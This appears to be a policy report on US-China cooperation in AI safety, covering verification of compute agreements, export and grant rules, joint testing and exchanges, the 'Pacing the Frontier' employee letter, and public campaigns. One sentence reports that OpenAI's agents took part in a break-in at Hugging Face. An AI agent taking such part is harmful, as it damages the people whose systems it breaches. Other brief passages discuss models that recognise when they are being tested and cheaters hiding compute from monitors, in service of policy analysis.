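Rerunning training requires access to the model and its data, which no company wants to show a rival, so it would have to happen on sealed computers that both sides trusted. Countries may not trust each other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to solve part of this problem by recording the data that passes between a group of computers and the outside world. Both methods are still research proposals, and even if they work, they would mainly show which computations took place.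 According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), researchers must still solve technical problems before countries can prove to each other that their AI systems have particular properties, such as refusing to take part in an attack.

Hidden chips are the weakest point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% of their maximum speed, that many chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 290 days, the threshold above which California's law treats a model as a frontier model. A cheat could therefore train a fairly large model at a site that satellites might miss, although the newest frontier models probably need much more computing.

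Epoch AI has located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips in specific data centres. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. If just 1% of those were in secret sites, about 34,000 chips would be hidden. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with inspectors, spies and whistleblowers should do better, but they would still find it hard to prove that no hidden chips exist.

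Better and cheaper checks could make an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development during which computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a country that cheats could reach the old frontier faster, leaving its rival less time to respond. In the paper's example, countries can sustain the pause through month 18.9. If both also carry out matching safety research that each can verify, they can sustain it through month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the assumptions, but the result is a good reason to develop verification methods before anyone has agreed on a limit.

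### Doesn't open publication already share everything?

Sceptics can argue that special arrangements add little because researchers already publish most of what matters. Chinese companies release some of the world's best open-weight models, and anyone can read most interpretability papers. According to data in Bucknall and colleagues' paper, American AI safety researchers wrote more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country from 2017 to at least 2022, although most of their papers had no foreign co-author. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) says that open weights have already made significant harm possible.

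The sceptics are largely right about general safety methods. If a government wants its rival to learn a better way to train honest models, it can usually let its researchers publish the method. A secret exchange programme would only slow them down.

Companies rarely publish their near misses, the tests their models failed or the full details of a break-in. Testers can't publish hazardous questions without helping the people they want to stop. An agreement lets a country share such information with a few people who need it instead of publishing it. Publication also can't prove that a country has told the truth about its chips, or make two governments use the same incident form.

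Publishing some research may even endanger an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from MIRI, suggests that an agreement might have to ban research on methods for training one model across many separate sites, because these methods would help a party that cheats spread its training over data centres too small to spot by satellite.

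## How could contacts at conferences grow into joint work?

Researchers who meet at conferences could build up to joint work in six steps. They first need secure access to the conferences, then working groups that continue between them. Teams in China and the United States could then run the same public tests, exchange researchers, share a research programme and finally try out ways to verify an agreement. Chinese and Western scientists have started on the first two steps, but there seems to be no jointly funded American-Chinese programme on AI safety and no joint trial of verification. Joint research intended for publication is mostly still legal. The larger problem for American universities is that their government increasingly refuses to fund work with Chinese institutions.

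### What does the law allow?

American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods, so explaining a controlled design to a Chinese colleague can count as an export. The main exemption is for fundamental research. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, defines this in *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* as research whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. BIS says elsewhere that a collaboration limited to such research needs no licence, even if the partner is on the Entity List. The 2018 Code of Federal Regulations also allowed researchers to share work intended for publication with foreign co-authors and the organisers of open conferences.

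The exemption covers what the researchers discover, but not controlled technology they are given for the work. They lose it if they agree to keep their results secret, although a sponsor may review a paper to protect patent rights or its own confidential information. This is a problem for some AI safety research. A joint study of how to detect lying in an open-weight model is exempt if the team publishes everything, but a study of whether a model could help make a virus more dangerous may not be, because a responsible team would withhold some of the results. That study might then need a licence.

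The government can also change how it reads the rules at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from other users that quickly, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order novel, because the department had long advised companies that letting foreigners use cloud software remotely was not an export. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A joint project that relied on those models would have lost more than two weeks, while one using an open-weight model could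 have continued.

The two governments' science agreement offers little help. They first signed it in 1979 and renewed it in December 2024 for five years from that August (Lan (2024), in *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*). The new version covers only basic research and does not support work on critical technologies such as AI, according to Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*. It doesn't forbid universities to work together on AI, but it no longer gives them official encouragement. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* explains that the text now applies only to work between the governments. The agreement includes a promise not to detain visiting scientists or stop them from leaving, but only for projects under the agreement, so an American who visited a Chinese university to work on AI safety would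 presumably not be covered.

Grant conditions limit American universities more than export law does. The Pentagon keeps a list of 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran that it considers a security concern, and a July 2026 update added prominent civilian universities. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) explains that Congress has barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research with listed institutions or their employees unless an official finds that an exception serves national security. In July the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, announced a similar ban covering institutions on any of the government's restricted lists. It had previously decided case by case, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*.

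A university can therefore lose its grants over research that is legal under export law. A professor might try to avoid this by having a charity pay for the joint work. That may not be enough, because in August the Pentagon told 30 universities to audit all their foreign collaborations or risk losing future federal research money. The Pentagon did not name the universities (Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026)), but a Fox News report relayed by Global Times' *Pentagon orders 30 universities to scrutinize ties with Chinese research partners* (2026) listed Berkeley, where Stuart Russell teaches. The audits led to more than 80 terminations, some of them "precautionary" and involving partners not on the list, according to a Pentagon release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation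 Results From Academic Institutions*.

Congress has considered going further. Moolenaar (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, proposed banning federal research grants to anyone whose collaborators have ties to a "hostile foreign entity". The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that negotiators left the ban out of the final defence bill for fiscal 2026.

China restricts the data its researchers can send abroad. CSIS notes that working with data in China has become harder since the Data Security Law of 2021. Data that officials class as "important" needs a security assessment before it leaves the country, and large transfers of personal information need an assessment or other safeguards. In March 2024 the internet regulator exempted data produced in academic cooperation, provided it contains no important data or personal information. A model's scores on a public test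 would normally be exempt. Records of real people's conversations with a chatbot might not be, and logs of a cyberattack on a Chinese power company almost certainly wouldn't be.

### Six steps

| Step | Example so far | Who could host and pay | What governments must do | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure access to conferences | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | Conference foundations; scientific societies | Issue visas in time; say which sanctions lists bar authors | Chinese authors who register also attend |
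| Working groups | The group behind the Singapore Consensus | Singapore; charities | Let staff of state institutes join | A tool or text finished between meetings |
| The same public tests | Several countries, without China | Singapore's institute with CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory; each pays its own costs | Very little | Both publish their results and explain any gap |
| Exchanges and joint supervision | Common in AI generally; no known programme for AI safety | Universities in Singapore or Britain; charities | Issue visas; let visitors leave freely | Joint papers; ties that outlast the visit |
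| Joint funding | Clean energy research from 2009; none known for AI safety | Each government pays its own scientists, or a third country pays | Make an exception to American grant rules | A second round of grants after a political dispute |
| Trials of verification | Nuclear test measurements in 1988; none known for AI | A Swiss data centre; both governments | Approve the trial and issue any licences | Each side catches most of the cheating that the other stages |

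Conference organisers can partly control who is able to attend. To avoid another dispute like the one over sanctions at NeurIPS, they could get written advice on sanctions before opening for submissions. They could also choose a country that is easy to enter, such as Singapore, which admits both American and Chinese citizens without a visa for short visits. Publishing how many people from each country registered and how many came would help show whether visas were the problem. None of this would help if Chinese institutions told their staff not to attend.

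*Working groups* already exist in a modest form. Singapore shared the secretariat for its May 2026 meeting with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. Lead writers from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI helped turn the two-day discussion into a report by July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report set out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving each agent as few permissions as possible and ensuring that people can interrupt it (Singapore AISI). A group of ten could go further by choosing one problem, such as models that recognise when they are being tested, and meeting online every month until it had something to publish.

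Xiao Qian of Tsinghua wants the governments' official dialogue to include a joint technical group that meets regularly. She also warns that researchers need to be able to take part without worrying that it will make future travel harder. That fear could easily leave a working group without members, because researchers can drop out without explaining why.

The main organisers seem to be moving slowly towards joint work. The Safe AI Forum also does research and advises other organisations (*Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*). In March 2026 it took a delegation to Tsinghua for a joint seminar on AI safety, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Neither the forum nor Concordia AI appears to have announced a joint research programme or a date for a sixth IDAIS meeting.

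*Running the same public tests* is the most useful next step because it produces evidence and needs hardly any permission. Both teams would use an open-weight model and public questions, so neither would have to share anything secret. Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation have held a workshop where people from several jurisdictions compared their testing methods. An institute could also present a small joint test as part of the official exchange of "best practices" that Bessent expects, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The most likely problem is a result that embarrasses one side's companies, so the teams should promise to publish the scores before they know them.

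*Exchanges of researchers* would correct a large imbalance. In 2023 about 124,350 Chinese graduate students were in the United States, while a reported 469 American students were in China (Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024)). Few young Americans therefore learn firsthand how a Chinese laboratory works. A doctoral student could enrol in Singapore, with one supervisor at Tsinghua and another at Berkeley, and work only with published models. The student would avoid long stays in China or the United States, but the Berkeley supervisor would still have to satisfy the university's auditors. Researchers at listed institutions have less chance of taking part in exchanges. Weng Dongdong, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, told Global Times that American partners had ended their ties with his university.

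*Joint funding* has a precedent in the US-China Clean Energy Research Center, a ten-year programme that the American energy department and the Chinese science ministry set up in 2009. It involved over 1,000 people from American universities, companies and national laboratories. Officials on both sides praised it but, according to the Congressional Research Service, some American companies complained that it ignored their worries about sharing basic intellectual property and helped China get ahead in electric cars. In 2017, American officials also identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came from projects under the science agreement and had brought American companies no commercial benefit.

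An AI safety programme could address much of this by requiring participants to publish everything and patent nothing, which would also help keep the export exemption. Companies in both countries could still use the results to build better products. The grant bans are harder to get around. Under present rules, money for work with listed Chinese institutions would have to come from a charity or a third country, and even then American universities might refuse it.

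*Trials of verification* could start small. Suppose a Swiss data centre sets aside a few hundred older chips. A Chinese team declares one training run and secretly carries out another, and an American team tries to find it from the chip records. Then they swap roles. Neither team would learn anything about the other country's real models. If they staged 20 hidden runs and caught 18, the detection rate would be 90%, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Academics could do this with public designs, but governments would trust the result more if their own engineers took part. That would need approval from security agencies, which have little reason to grant it quickly.

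### Where could they meet?

Singapore is the best place for the first five steps. It has already hosted two scientific exchanges, and it has a government institute that can run tests itself. It belongs to the network of testing institutes, which China has not joined, but researchers from CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory still came in May 2026. The main risk is that Washington or Beijing might one day press Singapore to choose between them.

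Switzerland suits official work better. Geneva hosted the 2024 American-Chinese talks and the UN Global Dialogue, and will host the next AI summit in 2027. Both governments have diplomats there who could follow a verification trial. Chinese visitors need visas, though, and Switzerland has no testing institute comparable to Singapore's.

Britain has more technical skill than either, thanks to its AI Security Institute. But it is a close American ally and coordinates the testing network, so Beijing would probably not accept it as a referee. Britain could still host students and scientific meetings.

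Hong Kong is convenient for an open conference because most Western visitors don't need a visa and its universities are strong. It is much less suitable for anything sensitive. Since 2020, the United States has applied the same export rules to Hong Kong as to the rest of China, so under those rules, handing someone a controlled design there is the same as handing it over in Shanghai.

The UN has the opposite problem to Singapore's. Every country belongs to it, but it has no laboratory. A UN agency such as the ITU could publish a shared incident form or testing protocol once a smaller group has shown that it works. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel and would probably object to a UN body running the tests.

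### Do unofficial talks achieve anything?

Sceptics say that the same few scientists keep meeting without changing what laboratories or ministries do. Some good evidence supports them. All four founders of IDAIS also sit on the 14-member steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Contributors to the Consensus include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which make some of China's strongest models. Government institutes from Britain, Japan and South Korea sent people, but the American testing center is not on the list. The people who could most directly change how the two countries build and test AI were often missing.

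The record since 2023 doesn't support the organisers' case either. IDAIS has held five meetings, and it is hard to trace a single law to them. Over the same period, American agencies made joint research more difficult. If Xiao, who favours dialogue, is right that the main obstacles are political, more meetings between technical experts will not remove them. She also describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand frontier AI while governments make the decisions, and meetings of professors do not narrow it.

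Defenders reply that the meetings prepare ideas and personal ties for a time when governments want them. The friendships that American and Soviet weapons scientists formed in 1988 and the Pugwash proposal for sealed monitoring stations give this some support. A possible example in AI is the series of meetings on AI and national security that experts from the Brookings Institution and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua began in 2019, five years before Biden and Xi's Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But that statement required so little of either president that they might well have agreed to it without any experts.

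People remember these cases because governments eventually acted. Nobody keeps a list of the dialogues whose ideas governments never took up. Accusations of spying in 1999 ended even Hecker's good contacts with Chinese weapons scientists.

The sceptics are right about what the meetings have achieved so far, but the defenders have a reasonable case for continuing them, mostly because a three-day meeting and a small secretariat cost little compared with the harm that even one serious misunderstanding over an AI incident could do. Chris McGuire, who doubts that the present relationship allows much more than the September agreement, still thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build confidence (VOA). But participants can also reveal more than they meant to, or come home falsely reassured, as some American scientists did after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak.

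Organisers could make it easier to tell whether these meetings influence governments. Before the next official round of talks, a working group could publish a specific proposal, such as a set of example incidents for the graded alerts that Liu Chong has suggested. If the governments later adopted those examples, that would be much stronger evidence of the group's influence than a shared phrase in a speech. Organisers could also give fewer seats to famous professors and more to the engineers who run safety tests at DeepSeek or OpenAI, and to the mid-level officials who would have to answer messages on the incident channel.

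## Can AI safety become a global movement?

AI safety is already an international field of research, studied in both China and the United States. It is not yet a global movement in the sense of a professional norm that AI developers expect each other to follow, or a public campaign. In 2026, more than 1,300 AI company employees called for the means to slow AI down, but nearly all of them worked for American companies. Public campaigns have collected many signatures but have little influence over Beijing.

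### Where the research happens

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses software to pick out AI safety papers from hundreds of millions of articles. The table gives figures for 2019 to 2024 from ETO's *AI safety*. A paper counts towards every country where an author's organisation is based.

| Country | Papers | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all papers | Share of the most cited papers |
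|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 2% |

No African or Latin American country is in the top ten. Tsinghua University published 588 of the papers, second only to Carnegie Mellon University with 646, and had more highly cited papers than any other organisation. Tencent and Alibaba each published more than Meta.

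ETO leaves out papers published only in Chinese. It also defines AI safety very broadly, so many of the papers it counts probably have little to do with loss of control or dangerous misuse. Even on this definition, safety made up only about 2% of AI research from 2018 to 2023, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. That earlier analysis put the American share at 30%, compared with 21% in the newer figures. Moving the period by one year can't explain such a large drop, so ETO has probably changed its method.

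Papers on AI bias, a related subject, are even more concentrated. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 389 papers with American authors and 60 with Chinese authors, including 13 with both. These joint papers made up 22% of the Chinese total and 3% of the American total. Few papers had authors from poorer countries.

Specialist safety groups are mostly American or British. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected safety papers from organisations such as METR and Redwood Research in California and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain. Lists like this also reflect which groups their compilers know. Smaller groups exist elsewhere, including the ILINA Program in Nairobi and AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town.

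There seems to be no reliable count of AI safety funding by country. The largest charitable funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is based in San Francisco, and the British government started what became its AI Security Institute with £100 million. The Chinese state pays for much of the work at Shanghai AI Laboratory and the country's universities, but it is unclear how much of that money goes to safety.

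### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The best evidence of a professional norm is the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Employees of leading AI companies published it on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask for a slowdown. They argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together.

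The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed (Willison, 2026). Earlier letters from employees had far fewer signatories. A 2024 letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff asking for whistle-blower protection had 13, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* describes a larger letter about military AI, also signed by people from rival companies.

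akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saved on the letter's first day, lists 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, which leaves only 18 from all other employers. The list doesn't say where people work, so nobody can sort them reliably by country. Some of Google's AI researchers are in London, as is the start-up Inherent, whose staff also signed (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)). One anonymous signatory worked for the French company Mistral. Nobody gave a Chinese employer. Someone at one of Google's offices in China could have signed, but the list doesn't identify anyone as working there.

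The signatories were a small minority of their companies' staff. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes an estimate that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind signed. The estimate covers only the first day and uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, which include people in sales and recruitment. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than these percentages suggest. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

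Support for the letter was broad but not very strong. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that slowing AI down could do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concludes that the signatories disagree with each other. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead, while Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China. Willison also describes a separate letter defending open-weight models, signed by other people in the industry.

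Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the letter's aim, while Meta declined to comment. Most signatories were therefore agreeing with their employer. Still, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first signatories, signed anonymously, so they evidently saw some risk in giving their names. A stronger test of the norm would be whether employees refused to work on a model that their company wanted to release without proper testing.

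### Do Chinese developers share the norm?

The lack of Chinese signatories is weak evidence of what Chinese developers think. The letter is a request for the US government to act, and a DeepSeek engineer would have had good reason not to sign a petition to a rival government.

Other evidence suggests that many Chinese developers don't want to slow down. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that Chinese companies released 16 models in one month as Amodei was calling for restraint. An engineer who had worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected the idea of slowing down because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. He is only one engineer, but better safety research would not answer his objection, which was about who would control AI during a slowdown.

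Senior Chinese scientists made a similar case at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, said that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He thought regulation should make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that experts at the forum supported safety measures and global cooperation alongside innovation.

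The seventeen companies' promises of 2024 and Zhipu's delay with GLM-5.3 suggest that Chinese developers accept some safety norms. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Zhipu was also the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments in 2024. A norm of testing models and fixing their weaknesses is therefore much more likely to spread across both countries than a norm of slowing down.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the letter, valued it for creating "common knowledge". If engineers in both countries privately want the option to slow down, but each group thinks the other doesn't, neither will ask for it. Each group needs to know what the other wants, and to know that the other knows what it wants. A separate Chinese statement, addressed to Beijing and published by a body such as the China Computer Federation, would be better evidence than a few Chinese names on an American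 petition, which would not create common knowledge. The signatories of the Chinese statement would be making the request to their own government.

### Public campaigns

Campaigners' main tool so far has been the open statement.

| Statement | Organiser | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety (United States) | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds of scientists and executives |
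| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Three research groups, in France and the United States | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations at its launch |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute (United States) | A ban on building superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | More than 100,000 people |

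Some Chinese scientists have joined these efforts. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 extinction statement and an earlier call to pause training of very large models, and in April 2026 he and Xue Lan joined a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders (MIRI). Both speak as senior experts rather than as leaders of a Chinese public campaign. The red lines campaign set the clearest deadline, but by early December governments had not reached the agreement it asked for.

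Signing a statement takes seconds, so signature counts are a poor guide to how many people would do more than sign. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, has volunteer groups in several countries and calls for an international halt to training the most powerful models. Its protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 drew about 60 people. The incidents of 2026 may have brought PauseAI and similar groups more supporters, but reliable membership figures are hard to find. Successful campaigns often start small, but they eventually need enough supporters to make politicians worry about losing votes.

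### What do people in different countries think?

People in China and many poorer countries tend to be more positive about AI than people in rich Western countries, according to surveys:

- The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China, India, Nigeria and Brazil, in late 2024 and early 2025. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies. Seventy per cent of all respondents thought AI needed regulation.
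- The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 people in 25 countries in early 2025, including India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico but not China. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI and 16% were more excited than concerned. Half of Americans were more concerned. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 44% in the United States.
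- The public relations company Edelman surveyed five countries in late 2025. In China 87% of respondents trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil and 32% in the United States.

These answers are hard to compare. Respondents may take "trust" to mean that AI gives correct answers, that companies won't misuse it or that the government has it under control. People in China may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Only about one in eight Kenyans and one in seven Indians told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, so many respondents may have had no firm opinion before the interview.

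The samples differ too. Pew interviewed people in person in many poorer countries and by phone or online in richer ones. The Melbourne study used online panels, which miss people without internet access. Suppose a panel can reach only 40% of a country's adults, and 70% of those it reaches trust AI. The national figure could be anywhere from 28%, if none of the others trust AI, to 88%, if all of them do, and a larger online sample would not narrow that range.

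None of these questions measures support for AI safety in particular. Someone can trust a chatbot and still want strict tests for models that could help make biological weapons. The 70% who want regulation are better evidence of potential support, although they may be thinking mainly of privacy or fake videos. All three surveys also predate the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How experts and campaigners change policy

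In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described how experts can bring rival governments closer together. He called a network of experts an *epistemic community* if its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards of evidence and a policy goal. When leaders face a technical problem they don't understand, they turn to these experts. Some get jobs in ministries or international organisations, and the policies of different countries become more alike. Haas had studied the plan to clean up the Mediterranean, whose participants included rivals such as Israel and Egypt. Governments supported the plan more strongly where marine scientists had gained influence inside the state.

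AI safety researchers only partly fit Haas's description of an epistemic community. The scientists who meet at IDAIS share beliefs about extreme risks and have a policy goal, but many other AI researchers think those risks are remote. The field's standards of evidence are also unsettled, because testers can't yet get reliably comparable results. Many leading experts work for companies that would gain or lose from regulation, so ministers may reasonably doubt their advice. Still, Haas's theory suits China fairly well, because it requires experts to have access to officials but doesn't require a free press. Xue Lan and Andrew Yao already have some of that access.

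In 1998, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described what they called the *boomerang pattern*. When a government ignores or silences a group at home, the group can send information to foreign allies, who persuade their own governments or international organisations to press the first government to change. This works best when the harm is physical, the victims are clearly innocent, it is easy to see who is responsible, and the target government cares about its reputation or needs something from abroad.

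AI safety is a difficult subject for a campaign in which citizens ask foreigners to put pressure on their own government. The worst harms haven't happened, and a future loss of control has no identifiable victims. Chinese citizens would also take a serious risk by joining such a campaign, because officials could treat it as foreign interference. Since 2017, Chinese law has required foreign charities to find an official Chinese sponsor and register with the police.

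Chinese campaigners have sometimes succeeded when part of the state agreed with them. In 2004 Premier Wen Jiabao suspended plans for dams on the Nu River after environmental groups, journalists and some officials objected. The political space for such campaigns has shrunk since then. Child safety may be the best remaining issue for campaigners, since regulators have already restricted companion chatbots.

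### What did the campaign against landmines achieve?

Six charities founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Surgeons and aid workers documented how mines killed and maimed farmers and children long after wars had ended. In 1996, when UN negotiations failed to produce a ban, Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty without waiting for the others, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

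The treaty still changed a great deal. Members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the open trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, even among countries outside the treaty. Recorded deaths and injuries fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, though other causes, such as the end of several wars, also helped.

These gains have proved vulnerable to war. Russia has laid mines widely in Ukraine, and the United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty. By 2024 recorded casualties had risen above 6,000. The ban held best in countries that didn't expect to need mines, which is a bad sign for limits on a technology that governments consider vital to their security.

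The campaign against landmines supports Keck and Sikkink's theory, because the victims were visible and what had harmed them was obvious. Military experts who doubted that the mines were useful also made it easier for governments to give them up.

Campaigners can't make a limit on frontier AI effective by recruiting willing countries and leaving the United States and China for later. A dangerous model built in either country could still harm people in countries that had agreed to the limit. A ban on landmines, by contrast, protects people in the countries that join, whatever the great powers do, because mines injure people where soldiers lay them.

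The landmine model suits rules about buying and using AI much better. Suppose 100 countries agreed that their governments would buy only models that had passed an independent test. If American and Chinese companies wanted to sell to those governments, their models would have to pass, even if Washington and Beijing never joined the agreement. Such a rule would do less about open-weight models, since criminals could still download them for free.

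### Who leads, and who gets access?

A movement led and funded mostly from the United States and Britain is easy to portray as serving American interests. In September the state newspaper China Daily compared the slowdown that American AI executives proposed to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" (The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*). The newspaper has its own political purpose, but Amodei had made the charge of self-interest plausible by combining his proposal with tighter restrictions on China. Campaigners who want Chinese support would do better to keep their demands separate from plans to preserve an American lead.

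American campaigners face a similar suspicion at home. Qian argues that people who say "but China" are expressing an anxiety that evidence about the two countries' models does little to calm. If she is right, campaigners who want to win the argument for a slowdown will need to show that China would accept matching limits and that others could verify its compliance, not just that Chinese models are behind.

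In poorer countries, many people worry that talk of safety will delay their access to AI. Governments ranked capacity-building above safety in the UN's 2026 consultation, and the American order of June 2026 that briefly cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models gave them a practical reason to worry. China has responded by offering help. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that President Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. The same month, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to call building rival AI systems from scratch a waste of money.

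Safety groups could reduce this suspicion by offering something useful. Researchers in Nairobi or São Paulo could test whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili or Portuguese, which would protect local users and give developers results they may lack. Local researchers would also need a say in what to study, because a training programme that taught only the priorities of Californian funders would confirm the suspicion.

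### Would a mass movement backfire?

Some supporters of AI safety fear that a mass movement would make it a partisan issue. Officials can often settle technical questions quietly while few voters care. Once one party adopts a cause, the other may oppose it by reflex, and each new government may undo what the last one did. American climate policy is the usual example. A loud campaign could also damage diplomacy, because Chinese officials might see American protesters as part of an effort to hold China back, while American officials might suspect China of encouraging them.

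Supporters of campaigning reply that AI is already political. Investors and executives who oppose strict regulation launched an American political fund in 2025 with more than $100 million, so if safety advocates stay quiet, politicians will hear mainly from opponents of regulation. The American public has not divided over AI along party lines so far. In 2025 Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The signatories of the superintelligence statement included both Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden.

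Leaders can ignore quiet expert work without facing consequences. Public fear of fallout, as well as scientists' work, helped bring about the 1963 nuclear test ban.

The danger of polarisation depends heavily on what campaigners ask for. A demand to halt frontier AI threatens powerful companies and invites the reply that China will win. Demands for independent tests or prompt incident reports are much harder to turn into a party issue. People in the United States and China can also make these demands to their own governments without asking for the other country to lose. American and European groups can campaign for such rules in public, while Chinese experts argue for matching rules through the official channels open to them.
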